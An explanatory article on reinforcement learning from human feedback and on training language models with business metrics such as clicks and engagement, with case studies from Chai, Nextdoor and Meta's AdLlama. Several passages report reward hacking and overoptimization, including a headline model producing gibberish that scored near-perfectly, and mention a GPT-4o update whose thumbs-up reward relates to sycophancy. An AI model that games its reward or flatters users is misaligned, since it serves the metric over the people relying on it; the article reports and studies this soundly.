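# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and from business metrics

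## How a reward is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems toward goals that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind made the method work on simulated robots and video games in 2017. OpenAI then applied it to language models, and by the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it was the standard way to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Companies now use much the same procedure with signals such as clicks, thumbs-up ratings, accepted edits and sales in place of hired judges' comparisons.

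In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible output. For a language model, the possible outputs are the answers it could write to a prompt. The *reward* is a number that grades an output the policy has produced, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. In the video game Pong, the reward comes from the score.

Most tasks have no ready-made measure of success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write that function. A designer can write a rough version, but training will then find behavior that satisfies it without scrambling the egg properly. The same problem arises with text. For years researchers graded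 machine-written summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with the judgments of human readers. ROUGE picked the summary that readers preferred about 57% of the time for ordinary models and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for the paper's best models.

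RLHF asks people to judge answers because, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Writing a rule that would sort all answers is harder still. Christiano and colleagues also found that people's comparisons were much more consistent than their absolute scores, so the method usually asks which of two answers is better and seldom asks for a score.

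### The three steps

The process starts with a language model trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given a question, the model may continue with an answer or with other text that often follows questions on web pages.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to reproduce those answers token by token. The resulting model answers in roughly the right manner, and both later steps start from a copy of it.

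The second step builds the *reward model*. The imitation-trained model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a *rater*, usually a paid contractor following guidelines, marks the better one. The two answers, with the rater's choice, form one *preference pair*. The reward model is typically another copy of the imitation-trained model with a new last layer that outputs a single score instead of predicting the next token.

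Raters supply choices, though, and the third step needs scores. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a piece of statistics from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

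Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 11 and 10 give the same result, because only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how often one will beat the other.

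Training runs this in reverse, from recorded choices to scores. For each preference pair the reward model computes a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

loss = −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

In the pair above, the reward model scores A higher than B by 1. If the rater chose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training widens the gap between the scores in the first case and narrows it in the second. The gradients with respect to the gap have sizes 0.27 and 0.73, so they cancel when raters choose A in 73 comparisons out of 100, and the gap settles at 1.

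So a score gap reflects how often people choose A, not how much better A is. A trivial improvement produces a wide gap if every rater notices it, while an answer with a serious factual error may still score higher if only one rater in four catches the error. The zero point of the scale is also arbitrary, so developers set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted all scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0.

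In the third step, reinforcement learning, the policy starts out as the imitation-trained model. It receives prompts, writes answers and gets a score for each from the reward model. Training then adjusts it to make the average of the following quantity as large as possible:

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives that answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability the starting model gave it. The first term is the learned reward. The second is the *KL penalty*, which penalizes moving away from the starting model. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number β scales the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.1 × log 10, or 0.23,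 from its score.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy trying varied answers when it might otherwise collapse onto a single one, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are unreliable for very different answers, and training a policy hard on unreliable scores leads to overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

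The choice of β greatly affects how strongly the policy favors better-scored answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known exact solution to this objective, in which the best policy gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Take two answers that were equally likely at the start and whose scores differ by 1. With β at 1, the policy produces the better-scored answer 2.7 times as often as the other, which matches the raters' 73% split. With β at 0.1, the ratio is exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1, so the policy almost always produces the better-scored answer of the two, even though more than a quarter of the raters preferred the other.

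### PPO, DPO and GRPO

Developers can't apply that exact solution, because the rescaling requires a sum over every answer the model could write. They approximate it with one of three algorithms.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples a batch of outputs, estimates how much better or worse than expected each one did, and makes several small updates on that batch. PPO discourages large jumps by capping the credit given for any one change in probability (*A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling. It rewrites the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities and puts that into the Bradley-Terry loss to train the policy directly on the preference pairs.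 *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and grades each against the group's average. This removes the need for the extra model that PPO uses to estimate how well an output should do.

DPO changes the training method but optimizes the same objective, reward minus a KL penalty, under the same Bradley-Terry assumption. Any flaws in the comparisons therefore carry over to the trained model.

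### Robots, summaries and instructions

In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a policy controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game rather than producing language. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one that looked better. Each choice took three to five seconds on average. The reward model learned from these choices while the policy trained on the reward model's scores, and the contractors kept receiving new clips as the policy improved. Because people make mistakes, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that any given choice was random.

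On eight robotics tasks, a policy trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons gave mixed results. The policy learned a good deal in most of the games, but it never cleared the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour, although no reward function existed for that behavior. People judged less than 1% of what the policy did. By the researchers' estimate, an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, so reducing the labor further would have saved little.

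When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning and then left the reward model fixed, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played endless volleys. The reward model had learned part of the goal from early play, but it had no comparisons from later play to learn from once the policy changed. They concluded that human feedback has to continue during training.

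Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in 2020. They collected 64,832 comparisons for the task of summarizing Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. In an earlier project, raters had approved summaries that the researchers thought poor, so this time the team trained its contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring agreement. Contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

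Readers preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained by imitation alone, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage came from length, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, readers still preferred summaries from a larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. The reward model also favored longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 63% of the time.

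*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then widened the task from summaries to nearly anything a customer might type. The result was InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, and most later descriptions of RLHF refer to its method. About 40 contractors, hired after a screening test, did the labeling. The imitation step used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and the reinforcement learning 31,000. To save time, contractors ranked between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The team also mixed some of the original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning step, because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

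Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the model it was built from. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. These contractors came from the group that had supplied the training data, so the team hired a second set who had produced none of it, and they favored InstructGPT at about the same rate. The reward model also generalized reasonably well to new contractors. It predicted the choices of contractors whose data it had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of unfamiliar contractors 69.6% of the time, both close to the 72.6% rate at which contractors agreed with each other.

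Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader idea of human values. The contractors had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess from the text what a customer wanted, and could guess wrong. During training they put helpfulness to the user first, but in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the learned reward and the evaluation measured slightly different things.

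### Four sources of reward

The Bradley-Terry loss needs pairs with a winner, and the third step needs a number for each output. Neither the pairs nor the numbers have to come from human raters, and people tend to call them "feedback" whatever their source.

A *rater's judgment* comes from someone who reads the outputs side by side, follows guidelines and usually has no personal use for the answer. A *user reaction* is a signal from one user about one output, such as a thumbs-down or an accepted edit. The user knows the purpose of the request, which the rater has to infer, but has no guidelines and often sees only one version. Image generators are a partial exception. Lambert describes Midjourney showing users several pictures for each request and training on their choices.

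A *population metric* is a rate or an average over many people's behavior. The usual example is click-through rate, the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times it was shown. One person's click is almost no evidence of which of two advertisements is better. An output can be scored this way only after a great many people have seen it, and none of them needs to have formed an opinion about its quality.

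The remaining source is a *program's check* that an answer is right. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Practitioners call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It suits mathematics and code, where a program can compare a result or run a test. The checks can also produce comparisons, since a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem form a preference pair.

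Since 2025, these checks have replaced much of the use of raters' judgments. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1-Zero model in January 2025 with only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the developers did this because they had found that a learned reward model was open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Reward hacking is behavior that earns a reward without serving the reward's purpose.

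Developers increasingly use rubrics for tasks where no single answer is right and simple checks don't work. A rubric breaks quality down into explicit criteria, and a language model acting as judge scores an answer on each. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that everything then depends on how good the judge is. A rubric is best seen as an indirect form of a rater's judgment, since the standards still have to come from somewhere. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using both checks and rubrics. Simple rules and test cases reward the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek has dropped the conventional reward model with its single score. Instead, the model in training judges answers against rubrics, supported by only a small set of human annotations. The company trains more than ten specialist models in this general way, using GRPO, and then trains one final model to match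 them all. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a result that combining checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions works better than using either alone.

How much AI companies still use human comparisons is uncertain, and they do not publish the proportions. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 conversation between Lambert and Timbers, who had worked together on training open models, Lambert says that reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Lambert guesses that some human preference data remains in use but that machine-generated data is used much more. Timbers is less sure that the shift was justified. The chip company NVIDIA ended the reinforcement learning of its Nemotron 3 Super model with a traditional RLHF stage and got large gains from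 it, and Timbers suspects that other developers dropped such stages more because of fashion than careful testing. Lambert also writes that reasoning models, which train heavily on answers checked by programs, still use large amounts of RLHF.

Rewards can also include user reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a weighted set of signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. For an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the company added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. After training, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns people to one of two versions, and compares aggregate metrics such as thumbs-up rates and usage patterns. User clicks can therefore serve both as a reward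 for individual answers during training and, averaged over many users, as a reason to release the model.

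## From trainers and search clicks to business metrics

In 2002, the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims trained a search engine by inferring the quality of its results from users' clicks. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do backflips by asking people to judge its attempts. Both projects needed a measure of quality that nobody could write down as a formula. Training on business metrics draws on both approaches.

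### Trainers who approve or compare

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin developed TAMER, an early system for teaching by approval, and described it in 2008 and 2009. A person watches an agent play a game such as Tetris and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. A model learns to predict how the trainer would respond to each possible move, and the agent makes the move with the highest predicted approval. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER doesn't add up the rewards an action will lead to later, because Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer who approves of a move has already thought about its consequences. Trainers could teach the agent to play Tetris passably within a few games, but they had to watch it play.

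Around 2011, several groups replaced approval with comparisons. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had a robot demonstrate one behavior after another while an expert judged whether each was better than the best so far. Johannes Fürnkranz, Weiwei Cheng and colleagues argued for comparisons using the example of cancer treatment. Planning treatment by ordinary reinforcement learning requires someone to decide how many points to subtract for a patient's death relative to a larger tumor. Any such number is arbitrary, but ranking two outcomes is often easy. In 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli introduced a method that asked for comparisons between short stretches of behavior, much like the clips that Christiano and colleagues later showed their contractors. The 2012 experiments used simulated answers.

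### Clicks as comparisons

Search companies already had people grading results. Joachims (2002) argued in *Optimizing search engines using clickthrough data* that experts' relevance judgments were hard and expensive to get, while every search engine had a log of what its users clicked.

Clicks are a poor measure of how good a result is. People read a results page roughly from the top, so the first result gets clicks partly because it is first, and a result far down may get none because nobody looked at it. Joachims therefore used clicks only to compare results. If a user skips a result and clicks one below it, the user probably saw both, so the clicked result counts as preferred.

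Suppose a page has five results and the user clicks the second and the fifth:

| Position | Clicked? | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | None |
| 2 | Yes | 2 beats 1 |
| 3 | No | None |
| 4 | No | None |
| 5 | Yes | 5 beats 1, 5 beats 3, 5 beats 4 |

The two clicks give four preference pairs, but none between results 2 and 5, because the user clicked both. If the user had clicked only the first result, there would be no pairs, even if that result was perfect. The rule is also biased, because the preferred result in every pair is the one lower on the page. A ranking model given the old positions could satisfy all the pairs by reversing the list.

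Joachims trained on these pairs with a method called the Ranking SVM, which gives each result a score and, apart from a penalty on large weights, minimizes this loss:

loss = max(0, 1 − [r(preferred) − r(skipped)])

The Ranking SVM loss is 0 if the preferred result scores 1 higher than the other, 1 if the scores are equal, and 2 if the preferred result scores 1 lower. The Bradley-Terry losses for the same gaps are 0.31, 0.69 and 1.31. Once the preferred result leads by 1, widening the lead no longer reduces the Ranking SVM loss, but the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling.

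The experiment used a meta-search engine, which pools the results of other search engines and reorders them. After training on a couple of hundred examples, the engine gave its particular group of users better results than Google did. An eye-tracking study supported treating clicks as comparisons. Joachims reports in *Reliable Feedback from Clicking Behavior in Adaptive WWW Search* that clicks accurately showed which of two documents should rank higher for a query.

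*Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) then extended the idea from single searches to whole sessions. People who don't find what they want usually reword the query, and what they click after rewording is evidence about what they wanted the first time. Radlinski and Joachims checked the preferences inferred from these clicks against explicit relevance judgments in a controlled user study.

A log can only contain comparisons between things the system happened to show. Yue and Joachims's 2009 paper *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* let the system choose its own comparisons. In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, a learner has to try options to find out how good they are, and bad tries count against it. In a *dueling* bandit problem, the learner sees only which of two options won, not how good either one is. A search engine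 can run a duel by mixing the results of two ranking formulas on one page and counting whose results the user clicks. Their algorithm changes the current formula's weights slightly in a random direction and compares the new version with the old one in a duel. If the new version wins, the formula moves a small step in that direction.

The cost of each duel depends on how far both contestants fall short of the best formula available:

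regret = [P(best beats first) − 0.5] + [P(best beats second) − 0.5]

If the best formula would win 60% of duels against one contestant and 70% against the other, the regret is 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.3. It drops to zero only when the system stops showing users results from anything worse than the best formula. Yue and Joachims proved guarantees for their method and tested it in simulation. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, covers the case with a fixed list of options. Christiano and colleagues also found that they needed fresh comparisons, because their Pong player learned to volley forever when it was trained on old comparisons.

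### Stars and searches at eBay

Feedback from ordinary users came into language generation through machine translation. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) studied eBay product titles machine-translated from English into Spanish. Visitors to the site could rate a translated title from one to five stars, which gave the researchers 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles.

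The users' star ratings were nearly worthless. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05). The annotators hardly agreed with each other either, so titles of this kind may be hard to grade. Users may also have been rating the photograph, the product or the whole experience of buying something on eBay instead of the title.

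Training on the stars confirmed this. The starting model scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Using the stars as a reward gave 28.2, and so did using randomized stars. In another version, a model trained to predict the ratings helped steer the training. The predicted rating rose by 1.5 points but BLEU did not change, because the predictor badly overrated translations with serious faults.

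Selecting translations by their star ratings added little. Training the model to imitate only five-star translations raised BLEU to 34.4, but a random selection of the same size gave 34.2, and imitating all the logged translations gave 34.5. The improvement came from seeing many product titles, which the starting model had never seen.

The second signal came from shopping searches on eBay. When a buyer types a query in Spanish, eBay translates it into English, finds products, and translates their titles into Spanish. If the buyer clicks a title, the words of the query are a hint about how that title should have been translated. For example, someone who searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) got a title that used "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock. Kreutzer and colleagues trained the model on about 160,000 examples, rewarding it for using buyers' own words.

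This raised the match between titles and queries from 46% to 68%. Training on the same logs without the query reward had already reached 63%, so the reward itself accounts for about five points. BLEU barely changed (34.5 against 34.4). The researchers also had to keep some ordinary imitation in the training, because a model trained on the query reward alone would have learned to write titles containing only the query. They tested the method on stored data, not on live shoppers.

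The paper suggests that behavior is a better training signal than ratings, but here the clicks only selected the examples, and the useful information was in the words the buyers had typed. A click on a title with no query attached would have given the model much less information about how to translate it.

### Headlines and the number of comments

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Clickbait?*, used reinforcement learning on a learned reward to write sensational headlines. They needed many positive examples and didn't want to pay people to label them, so they used headlines with many comments from Tencent News, a Chinese news site. For negative examples they used headlines written by a summarization model, assuming that a summary loses what made the original exciting.

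The resulting scorer agreed with human judges on 65% of 100 test headlines, compared with 50% for guessing. The obvious alternative, comparing headlines with many comments to headlines with few, reached only 60%, which slightly weakens the case that comment counts measure sensationalism. The scorer may have partly learned to tell human-written headlines from machine-written ones.

With this score as the reward, reinforcement learning soon found the scorer's mistakes. One headline began sensibly with "Ten design principles for wearable devices" and trailed off into "this message message pity introduction". It scored 0.99996 out of 1. Xu and colleagues' remedy was to vary the mix of training from one example to the next. With s as the score of the existing headline, the loss was:

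loss = (1 − s) × reinforcement loss + s × imitation loss

The model mostly learns to copy headlines that are already sensational (s near 1), but when a headline is dull, it mostly learns to generate one that scores higher.

Human judges called 60.8% of the final model's headlines sensational, compared with 42.6% for the plain summarizer and 57.8% for headlines written by people. Fluency stayed at about 79%. The model had learned to use questions, large numbers and emotional phrases. In one example, the summarizer's headline said that a Nikon camera reportedly left black spots on photographs, while the final model's headline began with "In Serious Trouble!" The experiment shows that a reward built from readers' behavior can change a model's style, but it did not measure whether the new headlines drew more comments or clicks.

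### Chatbots that keep people talking

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, did measure behavior, on a very large scale. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) followed the first two of InstructGPT's three steps. They fine-tuned a language model with 6 billion parameters on novels and other literature, because ordinary conversation data had made it dull, and then trained a reward model on users' chats. For the last step they used best-of-N sampling, which leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. The chatbot wrote four responses to each message, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest.

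The labels came from the chats themselves. In one version, a response counted as good if the user went on to send more messages. In another, it counted as good if the user didn't press the button asking for a different response. A third version required both. Irvine and colleagues ran all three against the unassisted chatbot for thirty days, each with its own group of new users:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
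|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that raised conversation length the most raised retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is probably real. Irvine and colleagues had introduced conversation length as a quick stand-in for retention, which takes a month to measure. Going by this table, a team that picked its reward model on conversation length alone would have picked the wrong one for retention.

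*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of the earlier chatbot Zo, similarly found that people who had very long sessions returned for fewer sessions. This is only a correlation, and people who chat for hours may differ from other users in many ways.

Star ratings were also a poor training signal at Chai. Users gave the top rating of four stars to 84% of the responses they rated. A reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. One trained to predict at least two stars lengthened them by 8.7%, presumably because bad ratings were rare and informative. Conversation length also depended on things unrelated to the text. When the researchers added one second of delay to each response, conversations became 3% shorter.

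These effects on real users are large, and they are better evidence that the method changes what people do than a panel of judges could give. But they are effects only on engagement. Irvine and colleagues assumed, without asking users, that people who stay longer and return are enjoying themselves.

### Email subject lines

A subject line is an easier case than a conversation because it has one purpose and the result arrives within days. The neighborhood network Nextdoor sends its members emails that each contain a single post, and for years the subject line was the post's first few words. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write the subject line instead. For a post about a petition in Papillion, Nebraska, ChatGPT produced "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" This was more informative than the original, but it got 56% of the original's click-through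 rate. The researchers thought it looked like marketing. More detailed prompts didn't help much.

So Nextdoor trained a reward model on live experiments that had shown each post's two subject lines to different groups of users. In each pair, the line with the higher click-through rate counted as the preferred one. The model learned from these pairs under the Bradley-Terry assumption, as it would have from a rater's choices. It then picked between ChatGPT's line and the post's opening words, so that a health alert, for example, could keep its original, more urgent wording. Sessions on Nextdoor rose by 1% and weekly active users by 0.4%. These gains cover a whole social network and come from changing one line of an email, though they are smaller than Chai's.

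Nextdoor's deployed system chose between finished subject lines, whereas Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra (2024) used A/B test results to fine-tune the language models that write them. According to Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, the resulting subject lines had a higher click-through rate than lines written by people.

The practice has since become common in marketing. Sudhir (2026), in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, calls fine-tuning on A/B test results the "standard solution" for companies that want engaging text. It can also go wrong in a way familiar from Xu and colleagues' work. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, standard fine-tuning on headline tests raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%.

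### Is this an extension of RLHF?

People who train language models on business metrics tend to present the work as RLHF with a different source of feedback. That is a fair description of the training methods. Irvine and colleagues modeled their pipeline on InstructGPT, and Zeng and colleagues took both the reward model and best-of-N sampling from work on RLHF. The description also fits the methods of more recent projects, such as AdLlama, Meta's model for writing advertisements; Meta's training of a chatbot on "Love" reactions; and the code editor Cursor's training on accepted suggestions.

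Learning from user behavior predates RLHF. Joachims was turning clicks into preference pairs in 2002, before TAMER existed, and learning from behavior was routine in recommendation systems by the time ChatGPT came out. Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, written around then, describes a system from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, that updates its recommendations from users' actions in real time. The post describes feedback from paid raters as higher in quality but smaller in quantity than feedback from people using a product.

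RLHF added a model that writes. A search engine trained on misleading clicks puts existing pages in a bad order, but a language model trained on a misleading reward can produce text that no one has written or clicked on, such as "message message pity". The reward model has no data for judging such text. RLHF uses the KL penalty to limit this problem.

Raters always see both answers, but users may not, which a company starting from RLHF can easily miss. In search, Joachims had already accounted for this by counting a click as a comparison only where the user had probably looked at the alternative. Nextdoor avoided the same problem by testing two subject lines for the same post. Chai's labels don't come from such comparisons. A chat can end because the response was boring or because the user had to leave, and Chai labels the last response as bad in its training data in both cases.

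## A complete case: Meta's ad text trained on clicks

Meta used a reward model built from clicks to retrain the language model that writes the ad text, whereas Nextdoor's reward model could only choose between existing subject lines. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called reinforcement learning with performance feedback (RLPF), and the resulting model, AdLlama. Meta carried out all three steps of RLHF and then ran a live test with almost 35,000 advertisers.

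### The tool and its first model

Businesses set up their Facebook ads in Ads Manager. When an advertiser types the text for an ad, a feature called Text Generation suggests other versions. In the paper's example, a bookshop enters "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today." and picks three of the suggestions to run alongside the original. Advertisers can also edit the suggestions, ask for more, write their own or ignore the tool. An ad can run with up to five versions of its text, and Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing versions more often.

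Meta released the tool in November 2023 with a model trained by imitation alone. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on rewritten ads. A larger Llama 2 model had produced the rewrites by following instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten" or "pose as a question". For a second version, the developers added rewrites by human contractors. These were often better than the machine's and less likely to contain invented facts, but they were also less creative and less varied.

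These examples taught the model what competent rewrites look like, but they didn't include data on whether anybody clicked on the rewrites. AdLlama starts from the second imitation model and adds that data.

### From ad records to preference pairs

Long before Text Generation existed, advertisers used an older Meta feature to test several texts of their own for the same ad. Only the body text changed, while the image, title and targeting criteria stayed the same. Meta recorded the impressions (the number of times the ad appeared) and clicks for each text.

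Suppose the bookshop ran two texts this way. The first got 66 clicks from 2,000 impressions, a CTR of 3.3%, and the second got 93 clicks from 3,000, a CTR of 3.1%. RLPF turns this into a preference pair with the first text marked as preferred. The pair records only which text had the higher CTR, so a lead of 0.2 percentage points counts the same as a lead of 2 percentage points.

Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions each. This gave them about 7 million pairs from data Meta already had, roughly a hundred times as many as Stiennon and colleagues collected from contractors for their work on summaries.

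The two ads in a pair differ only in their text, so the researchers attribute the difference in CTR to it. This is mostly reasonable, though the two texts may have reached different people. Meta's delivery system picks an ad for each impression partly by predicting how the viewer will respond, as *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains.

Most advertisers care about clicks only because clicks can lead to sales. In a footnote, Jiang and colleagues call CTR a proxy for the conversion rate, the number of purchases or other conversions per impression. They used clicks because conversions are rare, which makes the conversion rate very noisy. The bookshop's first text got 66 clicks. If one click in fifty led to a sale, the text would have sold one or two books, and most comparisons between texts would be decided by chance.

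### Predicting the winner

The researchers also tried a simpler reward model that predicted each text's CTR directly. It was worse at ranking similar texts, which is what matters here. They don't say why, but one likely reason is that CTR depends heavily on what the ad is for.

Suppose two texts for a restaurant have CTRs of 5.4% and 5.0%, and two texts for an estate agent have CTRs of 1.2% and 1.0%. A model could predict 5.2% for any text about food and 1.1% for any text about houses. Those predictions would account for more than 99% of the variation in the four numbers, but they would not show which restaurant text did better. Training on pairs prevents this, because both texts in a pair advertise the same business, so the model can reduce its loss only by learning something about the wording.

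The reward model was trained on the pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. It picked the winner in about 57% of pairs it had not seen in training, compared with 50% for random guessing. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of contractors whose labels it had not trained on about 70% of the time. Clicks are noisy, so the wrong text is probably marked as the winner in some pairs. The two texts are also often close in quality, since the same advertiser wrote both for the same ad.

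A reward model this weak is a poor guide to any single ad. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a later project at Meta. The team trained a similar Bradley-Terry model on past A/B tests, used it to help prepare 50 versions of a promotional email, and sent the versions to 5.1 million people. The version that the model scored highest came 43rd, below the average version written by a person.

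Lee and colleagues argue that such a model is still good at drawing up a list of candidates. Its 30 highest-scored versions included five of the six that beat the best human-written one, but 30 versions picked at random from the 50 would have included 3.6 on average. However, the model had already helped to choose those 50, which made the remaining differences harder to predict.

Reinforcement learning can use the scores even if they don't pick the right winner for every ad. If some kind of wording wins slightly more often across millions of pairs, the reward model can learn this, and a policy trained on its scores will use that wording more. Only a live test can show whether this brings more clicks.

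### Training the writer

In the third step, the policy receives an advertiser's text and writes a variation, which the reward model scores. The researchers had about 5.5 million human-written texts to use as prompts. They trained the policy with PPO to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] − α · length(y)

Here x is the original text and y is the variation. The first two terms are the learned reward and the KL penalty, as in ordinary RLHF. The third is a length penalty, which subtracts α for each token in the variation. If α were 0.005, the penalty for a variation 40 tokens longer than another would be 0.2 larger.

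Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the model tended to write texts that were too long. Stiennon and colleagues' summarizers had also drifted toward longer texts. The penalty lowers the policy's reward for long texts but does not correct any bias toward length in the reward model. AdLlama therefore learned from the researchers' decision about how heavily to penalize length as well as from clicks.

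As in ordinary RLHF, a low β makes the policy strongly favor a variation that the reward model only slightly prefers. Suppose two variations have equal length and were equally likely at the start, and the reward model expects one to beat the other 57% of the time, which is a score gap of 0.28. The paper doesn't give its value of β, but if β were 0.1, the best policy would write the favored variation about 16 times as often as the other. It would do so even if the reward model favored the wrong variation.

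PPO reliably raised the reward model's score, but after a certain number of training steps the ads started to get worse, with irrelevant or repetitive text. The researchers attributed this to overoptimization, which the KL penalty had evidently not prevented. They had to decide which *checkpoint* (a copy of the model saved partway through training) to use.

They made the choice in two ways. First, they scored the ads with a second reward model, trained on a different part of the data. Both models should learn the real patterns in what people click, but their accidental errors should differ. If the first model's score keeps climbing and the second's doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the first.

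The paper gives no figures for this check, but Lee and colleagues published results from a similar one. They had a language model revise ads up to three times, guided by one scoring model, and then graded the results with another model trained on separate experiments. They settled on a single round of revision, after which the average gain was 0.36 by the second model's scores. After three rounds, the gain was only 0.16 by those scores, but still 0.28 by the scores of the model that had guided the revisions.

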